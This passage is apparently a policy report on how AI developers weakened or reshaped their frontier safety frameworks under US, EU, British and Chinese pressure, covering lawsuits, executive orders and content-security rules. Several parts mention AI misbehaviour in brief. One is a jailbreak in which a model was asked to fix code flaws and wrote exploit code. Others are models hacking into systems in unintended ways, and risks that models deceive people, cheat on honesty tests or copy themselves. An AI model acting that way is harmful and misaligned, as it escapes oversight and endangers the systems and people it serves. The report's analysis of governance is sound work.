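A third change probably matters more for safety. Microsoft had promised to repeat its in-depth assessments of a model's dangerous capabilities at least every six months, but it now repeats them only if a deployed model's risk profile materially changes. Microsoft did not attribute this change to the law. It described the change as alignment with "emerging industry standards", which looks more like imitating other companies than obeying a regulator. Microsoft still screens its models every six months with general tests of abilities such as reasoning and software engineering, which limits the loss of safety.

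Some of what Microsoft took from the law strengthened its policy. It added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of risks, though it has not yet written thresholds for either. It also promised to publish material revisions within 30 days. Despite SB 53 and its competitors' retreat from such promises, Microsoft kept, word for word, its promise to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

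### Meta allows the release of high-risk models with mitigations

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the company's new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous", but one change appears to make it less rigorous. Under the old policy, if tests showed that a model would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe, Meta would not release it and would work to reduce the risk to a moderate level. The new policy allows Meta to deploy such a model if mitigations reduce the risk to moderate and Meta has strong additional evidence that they can withstand attack.

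Meta stated the change openly in its changelog, as a move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Zhu codes it as a weakening that also contains a strengthening, which seems right. Under the old text, staff already had to reduce the risk to moderate, so Meta could have argued that it could release a model once they had. The new text explicitly allows this and adds a requirement about attacks. But it still replaces a flat refusal with conditions, and Meta itself will judge whether they are met.

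This change is weak evidence that Meta absorbed its regulators' norms. SB 53 doesn't tell developers when to release a model. The European Code allows release once a company has made the risks acceptable, but Meta refused to sign it. OpenAI and Microsoft also had similar rules in their own policies before the Code was final. Meta published the framework together with a safety report on a new model, Muse Spark, so competition and the needs of a product launch explain the change at least as well as the law does.

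The 57 new commitments are harder to attribute. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and now loss of control. SB 53 also covers loss of control and had been in force for three months when the framework came out, so it may well have prompted this addition. But Meta's three risk domains do not include nuclear and radiological weapons, which SB 53 also covers, or harmful manipulation, whose inclusion would have been the best sign of European influence.

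Meta had also narrowed its *Frontier AI Framework*, without changing the version number. The text published in February 2025 covered forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The file that replaced it in March 2025 no longer covered models that only match those capabilities. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced under the same label, and only Meta's had material changes. Meta made its change six months before California's governor signed SB 53, so the law is an unlikely cause.

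### Google DeepMind drops a number

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerns models that speed up AI research. Until September 2025, a model reached it if it "can or has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster than from 2020 to 2024 (for example, twice as fast). In version 3.0 of its framework, the company removed the example and the dates. A model now reaches the threshold if it has been used to make progress substantially faster than "historical rates".

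Without fixed dates, the baseline can move. Suppose AI progress ran at a pace of 100 from 2020 to 2024 and has since gradually risen to 150. Under the old wording, the threshold would be about 200. If staff now treat the recent pace as the historical one and still look for a doubling, the threshold would be 300. An organisation's standard could drift this way without anyone deciding to loosen it.

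The new wording also excludes models that could accelerate research but have not yet done so. This may be the greater loss, because a threshold is useful mainly if it triggers safeguards before the danger arises. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, so Zhu counts the change as partially announced.

When Google dropped the number, it moved away from the European Code on this point, since the Code, which Google had signed, calls for measurable risk tiers. SB 53 neither required nor discouraged the number, so its removal is not evidence of norm absorption. Google may have wanted to avoid a precise promise that a future law could enforce, but there is no public evidence of this. The same revision brought Google closer to the Code on another subject by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation, which does appear to come from the Code.

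### xAI swaps a number for European vocabulary

xAI has revised its framework four times and, as far as Zhu could find, has never published an account of what it changed. Its revision of June 2026 combines what happened at Microsoft and at Google DeepMind. In the previous version, xAI would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. That was a low bar, but outsiders could check it. The new version replaces it with "systemic risk acceptance criteria" that include a margin of security.

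The vocabulary almost certainly comes from the EU's Code, whose safety chapter xAI had signed. That chapter includes both acceptance criteria and a safety margin. xAI issued this version about a month before the AI Office gained the power to impose fines. But the Code calls for measurable tiers, so xAI adopted the regulator's language while removing the kind of measurement the regulator wanted. xAI may have given the AI Office more detail in private.

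Zhu counted 44 material changes in xAI's June revision. If the revised document is xAI's framework under California's SB 53, the law's 30-day rule on justifying material modifications applied to it. xAI published no explanation, and the Attorney General could ask why, though SB 53 does not define "material modification" and Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law.

### How far to trust the coding

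Zhu designed the codebook, had a hypothesis about the results and made the final decision on disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. Language models made the first pass, repeated it three times and recoded the disputed rows. Two further models checked a sample of fifty. All of these models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and 165 of the 392 changes used to measure silence came from Anthropic's revisions. There is no sign that this biased the results, but human coders would be a better check.

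The finding that most changes to existing promises loosened them is much more reliable than any exact figure for the share made silently. In the sample of fifty, the models' agreement with Zhu was above 0.9 on whether a change was material and on which direction it took, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on whether a company had announced a change was only about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were about the line between "announced" and "partially announced". The lenient silent rate also fell from 53 per cent in an earlier round of coding to 30 per cent in the final one, while the share of weakenings barely changed.

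The study measures the text of the frameworks, and practice may differ. Microsoft may still discuss its policy twice a year, and a company that kept a promise in writing may never have followed it. Some weakenings may be sensible corrections, made after a company learned that a test was useless or a threshold was badly drawn, and the count can't separate these from retreats.

### Scores at a single moment

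A company that promised more also has more to weaken. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Anthropic had the strongest policy by this measure shortly before it made the most weakenings in Zhu's collection. Cohere, whose framework contained little that could be weakened, has made none.

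A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so the low scores don't simply reflect impossible standards. The gap is widest in governance, where the best practices would earn 75 per cent and the median company gets 20. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, which helps explain why their standards are so easy to change. Stelling and colleagues point out that when a limit is explicit, people can see when a company loosens it.

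These scores measure whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company follows it. They are also out of date for half the companies, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI have since issued new versions of their frameworks.

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence collected up to June 2026. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. (Microsoft was not included.) The index reports that the first four had all weakened or voided promises to pause, and one reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". These findings point in the same direction as Zhu's, but they are not fully independent because both draw on the same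 published documents.

The grades also suggest that accepting the European Code and having a strong public policy are different things. Mistral signed the whole Code but had published no framework and received an F, while Meta refused to sign and rose from sixth to fourth place overall. The experts' judgement was partly subjective, since they could weigh the evidence within each area as they liked. The institute that organised the grading is not neutral either, as it campaigns on AI risk and counts support for a call to prohibit superintelligence among its indicators. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which sponsored SB 53.

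For this edition, the institute gave reviewers the relevant provisions of SB 53, the RAISE Act, an Illinois bill and the European Code as a baseline for each area, but told them to use their own judgement and not to treat them as a grading scale. Outside critics have so far measured companies against their earlier promises or the practices of older industries. If critics start to measure companies mainly against legal requirements, a company that cuts its policy back to the legal minimum will face less criticism for it.

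## American and British governments turn from AI safety to security

In 2025 the British and American governments each dropped the word "safety" from the name of the institute that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Neither institute could order a company to do anything, so developers were free to ignore the change. American developers had less freedom in 2026, when their government used its buying power and export controls to get things that no AI law required.

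### What left the institutes' remits

Britain went first, on 14 February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, turned the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes the institute's focus as serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". According to eWeek, its stated goal when it opened in 2023 was to "explore all the risks", including social harms.

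The change may have been smaller than it sounded. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Loss of control also stayed on the government's agenda. In a written statement ten days later (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025), Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and called the institute critical to the response.

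The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models, but it would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Such as" leaves room for other dangers, but "demonstrable" makes it harder to justify work on dangers that nobody has yet observed. In mid-2025 those still included most scenarios in which a model escapes its developer's control.

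CAISI also received tasks that had little to do with the safety of American models. It would look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems and defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Five weeks later, the European Union published its Code of Practice. In an opinion article, Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

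### Whether the companies followed

Both institutes continued testing models under their new names. The earlier American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave the government access to "major new models" before and after their release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not provide for any public account of the tests and did not cover the other leading developers. OpenAI removed its general promise of government access from its main safety policy in April 2025, between the two renamings, but both institutes still tested GPT-5.3-Codex before its release in February 2026.

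Anthropic restated its side of the arrangement in *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 2026), after a dispute with the government over that model. It promised expanded early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier in areas relevant to national security". This condition is narrower than "major new models", since a model might be much better at persuasion without being relevant to national security. But the access is more extensive, because officials can test the safeguards as well as the model, work alongside Anthropic's engineers, and use computing power that the company provides. Anthropic said that these promises combined existing practice with new proposals, so the narrower condition may not replace the older agreement.

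There is less evidence that the companies adopted the governments' list of dangers. Anthropic and OpenAI had never set thresholds for bias in their frontier safety frameworks, so when Britain dropped the subject, it moved closer to what the companies already did. Anthropic removed cyber operations from its voluntary policy in February 2026, just as cyberattacks were becoming Washington's main concern. It also kept its thresholds for sabotage by AI systems and for automated research, neither of which appears on CAISI's list. OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework is the most likely case of influence, though only the timing suggests a political motive. It came two months after the British change and under an American administration that complained of censorship.

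The companies' vocabulary shifted in places. In the British press release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would work with the institute "to ensure secure deployment". But that same day Anthropic signed an agreement with the British government on using AI in public services, and a friendly quotation in a partner's press release doesn't show that the company's staff thought differently about risk.

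### The Defense Department asks for any lawful use

The American government could change a developer's commitments more directly by writing its own terms into a contract. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened when Anthropic refused some of those terms, relying mostly on undisputed facts.

The Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a special version of Anthropic's model, in March 2025. That July it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous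 warfare.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general rule, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract through which the department buys AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. A promise to obey the law didn't satisfy him on this point, since a use can be lawful only because no legislature has considered it yet.

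Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage. The department might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The judge, Rita Lin, later pointed out that these threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

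Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred any company that does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within about a week, the Treasury, the State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and many other agencies had begun to cut off or restrict access to Claude.

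Anthropic therefore kept a commitment when doing so was expensive, although it had already accepted the department's view on most other uses. On the day of the meeting with Hegseth, it also brought into force the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the promise about when to pause training new models. The court's account does not connect the two events. The department wanted fewer limits on how it could use Claude, and the promise to pause did not limit that use.

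OpenAI's terms are harder to establish. It announced a deal with the department at about the time Anthropic lost the department's business. Hegseth's January memorandum required the "any lawful use" clause in every such contract, so OpenAI presumably agreed to it. According to a press report in the court record, OpenAI and the department had also allegedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". If OpenAI accepted both the clause and the safety layer, it gave up the contractual veto that Anthropic wanted and relied on technical safeguards for at least some of the same purpose. But Amodei was an angry competitor when he wrote the memo, so it is poor evidence of how well those safeguards work.

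### How a customer can act as a regulator

An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, but the Defense Department can also restrict what its contractors buy, which gives its contract terms some of the force of law. Suppose a lab earns $200 million a year from the department, $300 million from contractors that use its models in defence work, and $2 billion from the same contractors' other business.

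| What the department does | Annual revenue the lab loses |
|---|---|
| Buys from another supplier | $200 million |
| Bars contractors from using the lab's models in defence work | $500 million |
| Bars contractors from dealing with the lab at all | $2.5 billion |

The lab refuses the same clause in each case, but the last penalty is more than twelve times the first. Other labs can see this and may change their terms before anyone asks. This is coercive isomorphism without a statute, and the department did not need a vote in Congress or a public consultation. Hegseth announced the penalty before completing the formal procedure for it.

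Anthropic sued over two designations that the department had made under different laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She set aside the designation before her and the wider ban on doing business with the company, although she accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers. The law in her case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found that Anthropic was not an adversary.

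The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law, two to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the court looked at what a supplier does to a product, regardless of motive, and held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it.

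Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that if a company can train its restrictions into a model, the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, as she thought Congress had been worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries. She wrote that under the ruling a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes both judges.

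Katsas's concern is reasonable for any army that depends on software it did not write. But the evidence before Judge Lin was that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude Gov, alter the model after delivery, or technically enforce the two prohibitions. One of the government's examples of refusals came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had fixed that problem.

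The ruling could matter well beyond this dispute, because developers protect the public from misuse largely by training models to refuse. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, another National Law Review article, notes that the government may now be able to use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A safeguard that a developer's own framework requires could thus count as a supply chain risk if the government wants it removed. State law offers limited protection, since California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

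By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). While the ruling stands, defence contractors that rely on Claude risk breaching their contracts. Anthropic has survived the loss comfortably. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a target valuation of $2 trillion. A smaller lab that depended on government work might have had to accept the clause.

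The government never really stopped wanting Anthropic's technology, either. Under secretary Emil Michael had written the memorandum justifying the designation, but on 4 March, the day the company received the formal letter, he wrote to Amodei about new contract language: "I think we are very close here". In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

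### Executive Order 14409 and its classified benchmark

Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and federal policy on frontier models soon came to centre on that ability. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a review of new models, which would work roughly like this:

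1. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold on it.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development reaches the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.
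4. The developer and the government together select the partners who get early access.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models. It also sets no standard that a model must pass. Nothing in this part of the order allows the NSA to stop the release of a covered model that it finds alarming.

The review period seems to be a compromise with the industry. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed the government 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order's period is much closer to 14. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the June signing followed the abrupt postponement of a nearly identical draft in late May. The signed version also added the Commerce Department,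 which houses CAISI, to the agencies that the others must consult. But the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the decision, and CAISI, the former safety institute, has at most an advisory role.

The secrecy has a legitimate purpose, because a public list of the most important cyber tasks could help attackers and would let developers tailor their models' training to the test. But it also keeps outsiders from knowing how strict the threshold is. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that the government could widen or narrow its review without telling anyone. The public can at least read the definitions in SB 53 and the European Code. The agencies' deadline was 1 August. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups were still asking Trump to publish the framework.

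The benchmark also measures only hacking ability, so a model that gave expert help with pathogens but was mediocre at hacking would not become a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test it under a voluntary agreement, but the order's 30-day review would not apply.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after the order ruled out mandatory preclearance, the government took a model off the market using export control law, which normally limits the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5, a version with few safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work, and Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with strong safeguards, to the general public. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the government directed the company to deny both versions to every foreign national, including those on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably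 check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both versions off for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later wrote that Amazon researchers had discovered the technique, and that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested its older models and some competitors' models and found that they could do the same. The company argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, the industry could release almost nothing.

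On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. It reports that the classifier succeeds over 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

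Anthropic set out four commitments to the government at the same time:

- early access for officials to new models and their safeguards;
- quick notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a shared, voluntary standard for all frontier developers.

By the report's standard, these commitments strengthen outside verification, although the verifiers are officials who need not publish anything. The new classifier is harder to assess. Anthropic accepted a stricter limit on behaviour that it still described as routine defensive work. If the company is right, the limit barely improved public safety and hindered people who defend computer systems. If officials knew of something worse, the limit may have made the public safer, but they have not published their evidence. Nearly all the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which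 had an interest in showing that the danger was small.

The episode also seems inconsistent with the government's position in the dispute over military use. One part of the government was arguing in court that Claude's trained refusals made it a security risk, while another took Claude off the market because it had refused too little. A defender of the government could answer that soldiers and anonymous members of the public should get different models. That is reasonable, and Anthropic had taken the same position when it offered separate versions of Claude, but it leaves the government to decide which refusals count as safety.

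Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this directive did not meet that standard. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do as much. If officials adopt the scale, they will judge future jailbreaks by a standard that the companies wrote after a suspension the companies thought unjustified. The companies would then have helped define what the government treats as dangerous, much as employers' personnel departments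 helped define what counted as discrimination.

### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol

In late June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI told the government about its plans for the GPT-5.6 models without waiting for a directive. At the government's request, it then released them only to "a small group of trusted partners". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI says it told the government which partners were participating. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* goes further and describes around 20 "government-approved" organisations, but OpenAI's own statement supports only the weaker claim that it shared the list.

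OpenAI's safety policy did not obviously require the limit. OpenAI judged that Sol, the strongest of the three models, did not reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not complete one on its own. OpenAI said its uncertainty about such tests was a reason for a phased release, so it may have been somewhat cautious anyway, but it attributed the restriction itself to the government.

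OpenAI followed the norm without adopting it, and was candid about its motives. It called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks" and said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers and defenders. OpenAI complied because it expected complying to be faster than resisting, and the suspension of Fable 5 had just shown how damaging a conflict could be.

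Lutnick's wording suggests that the government saw itself as approving models. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Executive Order 14409 had not created any power to approve models. But by the end of June, both leading developers had either kept a model from the general public until the government was satisfied or agreed to do so for a time, and both said they wanted a more predictable version of the process. They objected to its secrecy and delays more than to officials seeing a model first.

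### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

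Under the one-page text, each company would monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the whole arrangement. The list of risks includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, as CAISI's did, and adds the models' "alignment", meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Companies would also have to make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. This requirement is probably a response to the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. CAISI had left this risk off its list fifteen months earlier, when it limited its focus to demonstrable risks.

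The accord restores outside audits, which OpenAI had stopped promising in 2025 and California's legislature had removed from SB 53. But it names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company works with an auditor that reports to that company's board. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards. This resembles the nuclear operators' private inspection body, except that rivals will not inspect one another and no licensing agency backs the arrangement.

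Meta had refused to sign the European Code but signed the accord, probably because the accord gives no authority the right to see Meta's documents or fine it. The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and several other companies attended without signing. Joining should be easy because the accord imposes so few legal obligations, so the missing signatures may reflect who was invited to sign more than the companies' views on audits.

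Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. The term could help trace Washington's influence on developers, as "harmful manipulation" did for the European Code. If developers start to use it for the models their frameworks cover, Washington will be the obvious source, and the new definition may determine which models are covered.

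### More testing, of fewer dangers

| Danger | British institute, February 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | The only subject of the benchmark | Named |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named | Named | Not in the benchmark | Named |
| Models acting against their developers' intentions | Raised in Kyle's statement | Not named | Not in the benchmark | Named |
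| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Named | Not named | Not in the benchmark | Not named |
| Bias | Excluded | Not named | Not in the benchmark | Not named |

Supporters of the turn to security can point to real work. The British institute gained a team on criminal misuse and closer ties with the Home Office, the defence ministry's scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre, which know things about attackers that no AI company does. American officials, the British institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The new framing may also have saved the American institute, because an administration that associated AI safety with censorship had little reason to keep funding an agency with "safety" in its name.

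But the testing began before the security framing. Anthropic dates its cooperation with the American government on pre-release tests to about mid-2024, when both institutes still had their old names. The bigger change was in which tests a developer could expect to have consequences. A company that finds a serious cyber capability now has to consider the NSA, the Commerce Department and perhaps a suspension. A company whose model discriminates against loan applicants, or flatters lonely users into dependence, has nothing comparable to fear from either institute. Because safety staff have limited time, this difference could move their work towards cybersecurity over the years, even if nobody decides that the other harms matter less.

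The critics also have a point about who the security is for. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute*, the AI Now Institute objected to the British institute's partnership with the military's scientists, arguing that frontier models in defence systems are themselves a threat to national security because attackers can exploit their weaknesses. An agency that both tests models for danger and helps its government use them has a reason to go easy on the risks of that use. There was a similar tension in the United States three days after Executive Order 14409, when Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the best frontier models widely available to their staff. The memorandum also requires those models to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Safety researchers want the same qualities, but a model can have all of them and still carry out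 the mass surveillance that Anthropic refused to allow.

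## Chinese developers under content-security rules

The Chinese government issued binding rules for generative AI services in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework. Most Chinese developers had not yet published safety aims of their own, so the regulator's norms had few others to replace. Officials can test a chatbot before its launch and keep it offline until they are satisfied, a power that SB 53 does not give California. They seem to use this power mostly to control the content of models' output. Severe risks became prominent in official documents later, and there is little public evidence that companies have changed their practices in response.

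### How a developer files a service

The rules, known as the Interim Measures, apply to public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes ordinary chatbots and image generators. Providers must assess the service's security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this "dual filing" because providers file the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative service with a provincial office.

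Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, describes how the process worked in 2024. This pseudonymous writer interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it, and their accounts sometimes conflicted. They agreed that the algorithm filing was largely a formality and that the second filing was much harder. Together with the official requirements, their accounts suggest roughly these steps:

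1. The company samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".
2. It compiles at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and several banks of test questions, then tests the model and fine-tunes it.
3. It writes an assessment report or hires an outside agency to do the assessment. Under the 2024 requirements, an in-house report needs the signatures of the company's legal representative and the people in charge of the safety assessment and its legal part.
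4. It submits the report, the keywords and the questions, and creates test accounts so that officials can question the model.
5. If the officials are not satisfied, the company fine-tunes the model and tries again.
6. After the launch, it employs monitoring staff, updates the keywords weekly and the questions monthly, and repeats its assessment after important updates to the model.

Scholars have disagreed about whether this process is a registration or a licence. Bit Wise found that regulators could block a launch, which makes the process work like a licence. However, one lawyer said that a company cannot really fail, because it adjusts its model and keeps reapplying, sometimes for a long time.

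The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes only the successful filings. There were 346 by the end of March 2025, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). By 31 October 2026 there were 1,245, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had also registered 955 applications that run on models already on file.

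### What the test measures

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets the current pass marks. It took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two cover inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

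| What the developer tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each time, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
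| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The standard is formally a recommendation, and the refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods. But the authorities wrote it to support filing, so a company that ignores it risks a delayed launch. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

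The bank of questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every political question. The model has to discuss these subjects without producing anything on the list of risks. This requirement can conflict with accuracy, since officials could treat a true but embarrassing answer as harm to the national image.

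The 90 per cent pass mark is an average, so a model can pass while doing very badly on some subjects. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 on each of the seven violations of other people's rights. A model that failed all 140 of these and passed everything else would score about 93 per cent. The refusal test might not catch it, because that test has to cover only the first two groups of risks. The standard protects privacy in other ways, such as by requiring consent for personal information in training data, but its output tests are much stricter about politics and discrimination.

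The 31 risks do not include help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Officials could probably place a question about making a weapon under terrorism or national security, but the test would show only whether the model's answer was acceptable, not what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals. This is a serious gap for developers that release their models' weights, as many Chinese companies do, because anyone can download the model and train the refusals away. The Interim Measures also cover only services offered to the public, so a company does not have to file a model that it just uses internally.

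TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, did mention severe risks in an earlier version of the requirements. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including models that might deceive people or copy or modify themselves, and the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But this warning was in chapter four, and the required assessment covered only chapters five to eight, so a company could pass without testing for any of these dangers.

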